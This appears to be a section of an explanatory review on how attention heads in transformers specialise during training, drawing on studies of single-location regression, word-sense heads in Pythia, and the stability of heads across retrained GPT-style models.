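To explain why heads might specialise suddenly, Catteau and colleagues analysed a task called single-location regression. Each input is a short sequence of vectors. All are random noise, except that one, in a random position, also contains a signal. The model has to output that vector. It has a single attention layer in which each head h consists of one vector k_h:

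output = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j softmax over j of (k_h · x_j / √D) x_j

Here x_j is the vector at position j, D is its dimension and H is the number of heads. There are no value or output weights to train, so the heads can differ only in where they attend.

In one version, the signal has two features. The first is always present with the same sign, and the second flips sign from one sequence to the next. A single head can use the constant feature, but using the flipping feature requires two heads, one for each sign. The table shows the possible outcomes in three dimensions. The constant feature lies along the first, the flipping feature along the second, and the third contains only noise.

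| State | Head 1 | Head 2 | Distance between heads | Alignment with flipping feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Different but unspecialised | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Specialised | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 and −1 |

In the specialised state, one head responds strongly when the second feature is positive and the other when it is negative. In the middle state, the heads are just as far apart, but their differences are unrelated to the signal. In a small training set, the correct vectors by chance have slightly unusual values in the noise dimension, and the heads can reduce the training loss by fitting these values. The resulting differences between the heads do not help to find the signal in new sequences.

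Catteau and colleagues found all three states. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, the heads stayed identical until the amount of data reached a threshold and then specialised. With a weak penalty, they passed through the middle state first, which delayed specialisation. A measure of differentiation, such as how much the heads' attention patterns differ, is therefore not evidence of useful specialisation. Researchers have to measure alignment with a feature or test the model on new data to tell the last two states apart.

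### Why stronger features come first

In another version of the task, all the features vary and some are stronger than others. As the amount of data grows, the heads recover the features in order of strength, each at its own threshold.

The first threshold has a simple form when the penalty is large. Let α be the number of training sequences divided by D, let λ now stand for the strength of the penalty, and let m be the heads' alignment with the strongest feature. For small m, the training objective is approximately

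constant + ½ (λ − αC) m²

C measures how quickly the prediction error falls as the heads begin to align with the feature. While αC is smaller than λ, alignment increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the best value of m is zero. Once α exceeds λ/C, the best value of m is nonzero. A stronger feature has a larger C, so the heads need less data to align with it.

The same number controls how long training takes. If the model sees new data at every step and there is no penalty, a small initial alignment grows exponentially:

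m(τ) = m(0) e^(Cτ)

With C = 1, growing from 0.001 to 0.01 takes 2.3 units of time, and so does growing from 0.01 to 0.1. The head seems to do nothing for most of that time and then specialise suddenly, although its growth rate has not changed. With C = 2, each tenfold increase takes half as long.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, March 2026) described these training stages. If the signal has a constant part, all the heads first move towards it together. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, this started after about one unit of time, and the heads began to separate at about ten. They then picked up the varying features in order of strength. Some heads started in an unhelpful direction and later moved to a better one.

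An early shared phase may also occur in models trained on real text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a transformer with small enough initial weights and no feed-forward blocks, the attention weights in every layer first approximate the same statistics about which words occur together; the layers diverge only later.

Even after specialising, heads in the simplified task combined features. With three features and eight heads, each head learned a different combination of signs, such as the first feature plus the second minus the third. This resembles the two neurons that stored a + b and a − b. A search for heads aligned with a single feature would understate how organised these heads are. When Sagitova and colleagues replaced the ordinary softmax with a version that normalises over all heads together, the heads tended to learn single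 features. In a similar task with images of handwritten digits, heads using the ordinary softmax mixed several digits, while heads using the alternative learned distinct ones.

These results come from one attention layer on artificial data. Catteau and colleagues also derived their thresholds using a method from statistical physics whose key assumption nobody has proved for this task, although their simulations agreed with the predictions. The BERT-Small experiment showed a similar sharp rise, but in a real model this could have other causes. The four grammatical links appeared together, so the experiment has not yet shown separate thresholds for strong and weak features.

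### Heads for telling word senses apart

"Lamb" means an animal in "the friendly lamb" and meat in "the marinated lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model make such distinctions. They used the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

The study measured how well a model separates word senses by comparing its vectors for the same word in two sentences. If the model separates the senses well, the distance between the vectors should predict people's judgements of how related the two uses are. The share of variance explained, R², was 0.15 for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and 0.52 for Pythia-410M. People's agreement with one another corresponds to an R² of 0.64. In both models, R² rose sharply between about steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

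In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 (counting from one) increased their attention from the ambiguous noun to the adjective before it at about the same time. By the end of training, one of them, head 2, placed an average of 0.76 of its attention on the adjective. Similar timing is weak evidence of a connection because much else changes in this period. For instance, the models also became much better at preferring "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". Rivière and Trott therefore tested the heads in other ways.

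First, they separated the adjective from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to the adjective, but Head 2 attended mainly to "of". Head 2 therefore behaves much like a previous-token head, although it attended more to these adjectives than to previous tokens in general. When the noun's meaning depended on a verb or another noun, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to that word. Pythia-410M had several heads that passed all of these tests, including one in layer 1 and one in layer 4.

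They then set the heads' query and key weights to zero at each checkpoint, so the heads could no longer use the words to decide where to attend. In Pythia-14M, this reduced R² by an average of 0.03 more than doing the same to two other heads in layer 3. Head 1 mattered more early in training and head 2 mattered more later, which the researchers call "passing the baton". In Pythia-410M, disabling the six most promising heads had an effect only 0.001 larger than disabling six others from the same layers, and there was no difference in the model's best layer. The heads whose attention looked most specialised were therefore the least necessary, probably because a model with 384 heads has others that can do similar work.

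Rivière and Trott repeated the attention analysis on nine versions of Pythia-14M trained with different random seeds. The timing was very similar, with the largest changes again between steps 1,000 and 2,000. However, the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the others.

### Matching heads across retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this kind of variation without choosing a task. They trained 26 GPT-style model designs from different random starts, running each design with two, four or eight layers 50 times and each 12-layer design, the size of GPT-2 small, five times.

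Head 3 in one run has no special relationship to head 3 in another, so each head first needs a partner. Bali and colleagues compared a head's attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another run, using 100 prompts, and kept the best match:

stability of head h = average over other runs of (max over heads g of (average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_g)))

A_h and A_g are the two heads' attention patterns on a prompt, flattened into vectors. A stability of 1 means every other run has a head with the same patterns.

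In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and lowest in the fifth, at 0.70. In the other designs with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was also 40% to 80% of the way through the model. Allowing heads to match those in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the middle heads had not simply moved to other layers.

A stability of 0.70 represents less agreement than it might seem to, because the first token can attend only to itself, so every head's pattern has the same first row. On a two-token prompt, if one head splits the second token's attention 0.9 to 0.1 and another splits it 0.1 to 0.9, their patterns still have a cosine similarity of 0.65. The shared row matters less in longer prompts, which could explain part of the fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

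Heads can also score as highly stable because the heads within a layer are alike. Heads in the early and late layers were more similar to the others in their layer than heads in the middle layers were. If all eight heads in a layer have similar patterns, each will have a good match in another run. Heads in the middle layers are more distinct, so each has fewer possible good matches. The study does not report how much of the dip in stability in the middle layers would remain after correcting for this.

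Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. In the simplified task, a stronger penalty on weights removed the state in which heads differ only by fitting noise. This may partly explain AdamW's effect, but Bali and colleagues did not test whether their unstable heads were fitting noise. Some unstable heads affect performance. Within each layer, a head's stability was only weakly related to how much ablating it harmed the model, but in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more.

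The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did, which fits the idea that different sets of heads can add up to similar results. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because Bali and colleagues used a similarity measure for the stream that ignores rotations, while their measure for heads counts them as similar only if they attend to the same tokens.

### Claims based on one trained model

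Some findings about specialisation generalise across training runs better than others. Wang and colleagues trained three more versions of the two-layer model. Of the four versions, two had a pair of induction heads and two had only one. The finding that models of this design form induction heads therefore held in every run, but the finding that one induction head specialises in code and the other does not cannot hold in a run with only one. Similarly, the word-sense heads developed at similar times across seeds, but in different layers.

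Even complete agreement between a few runs leaves much uncertainty. If a head appears in all n runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on the probability that it appears in a new run is 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 5% for one run, 47% for four, 72% for nine and 94% for 50. Most of the heads described in earlier sections come from a single run. For example, layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, one of which needs a longer match. That layer is about halfway through the model, where Bali and colleagues found heads hardest to match across runs. A retrained GPT-2 small would probably have induction heads, but it might divide the work between them differently.

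A study that makes a general claim about a head should retrain the model, search every layer for the head's function instead of checking the same head number, and report how many runs have it. Attention patterns alone are not enough to match heads across runs, since two heads can attend to the same tokens and write different information.

Retraining a large commercial model even a few times would be extremely expensive, so researchers can rarely test at that scale whether a specialised component reappears across training runs. Claims about a single trained model do not require this test. For example, anyone who wants to explain or monitor Claude Haiku 3.5 can study its same-set head whether or not another training run would produce it. After retraining, they would have to look for the head again.
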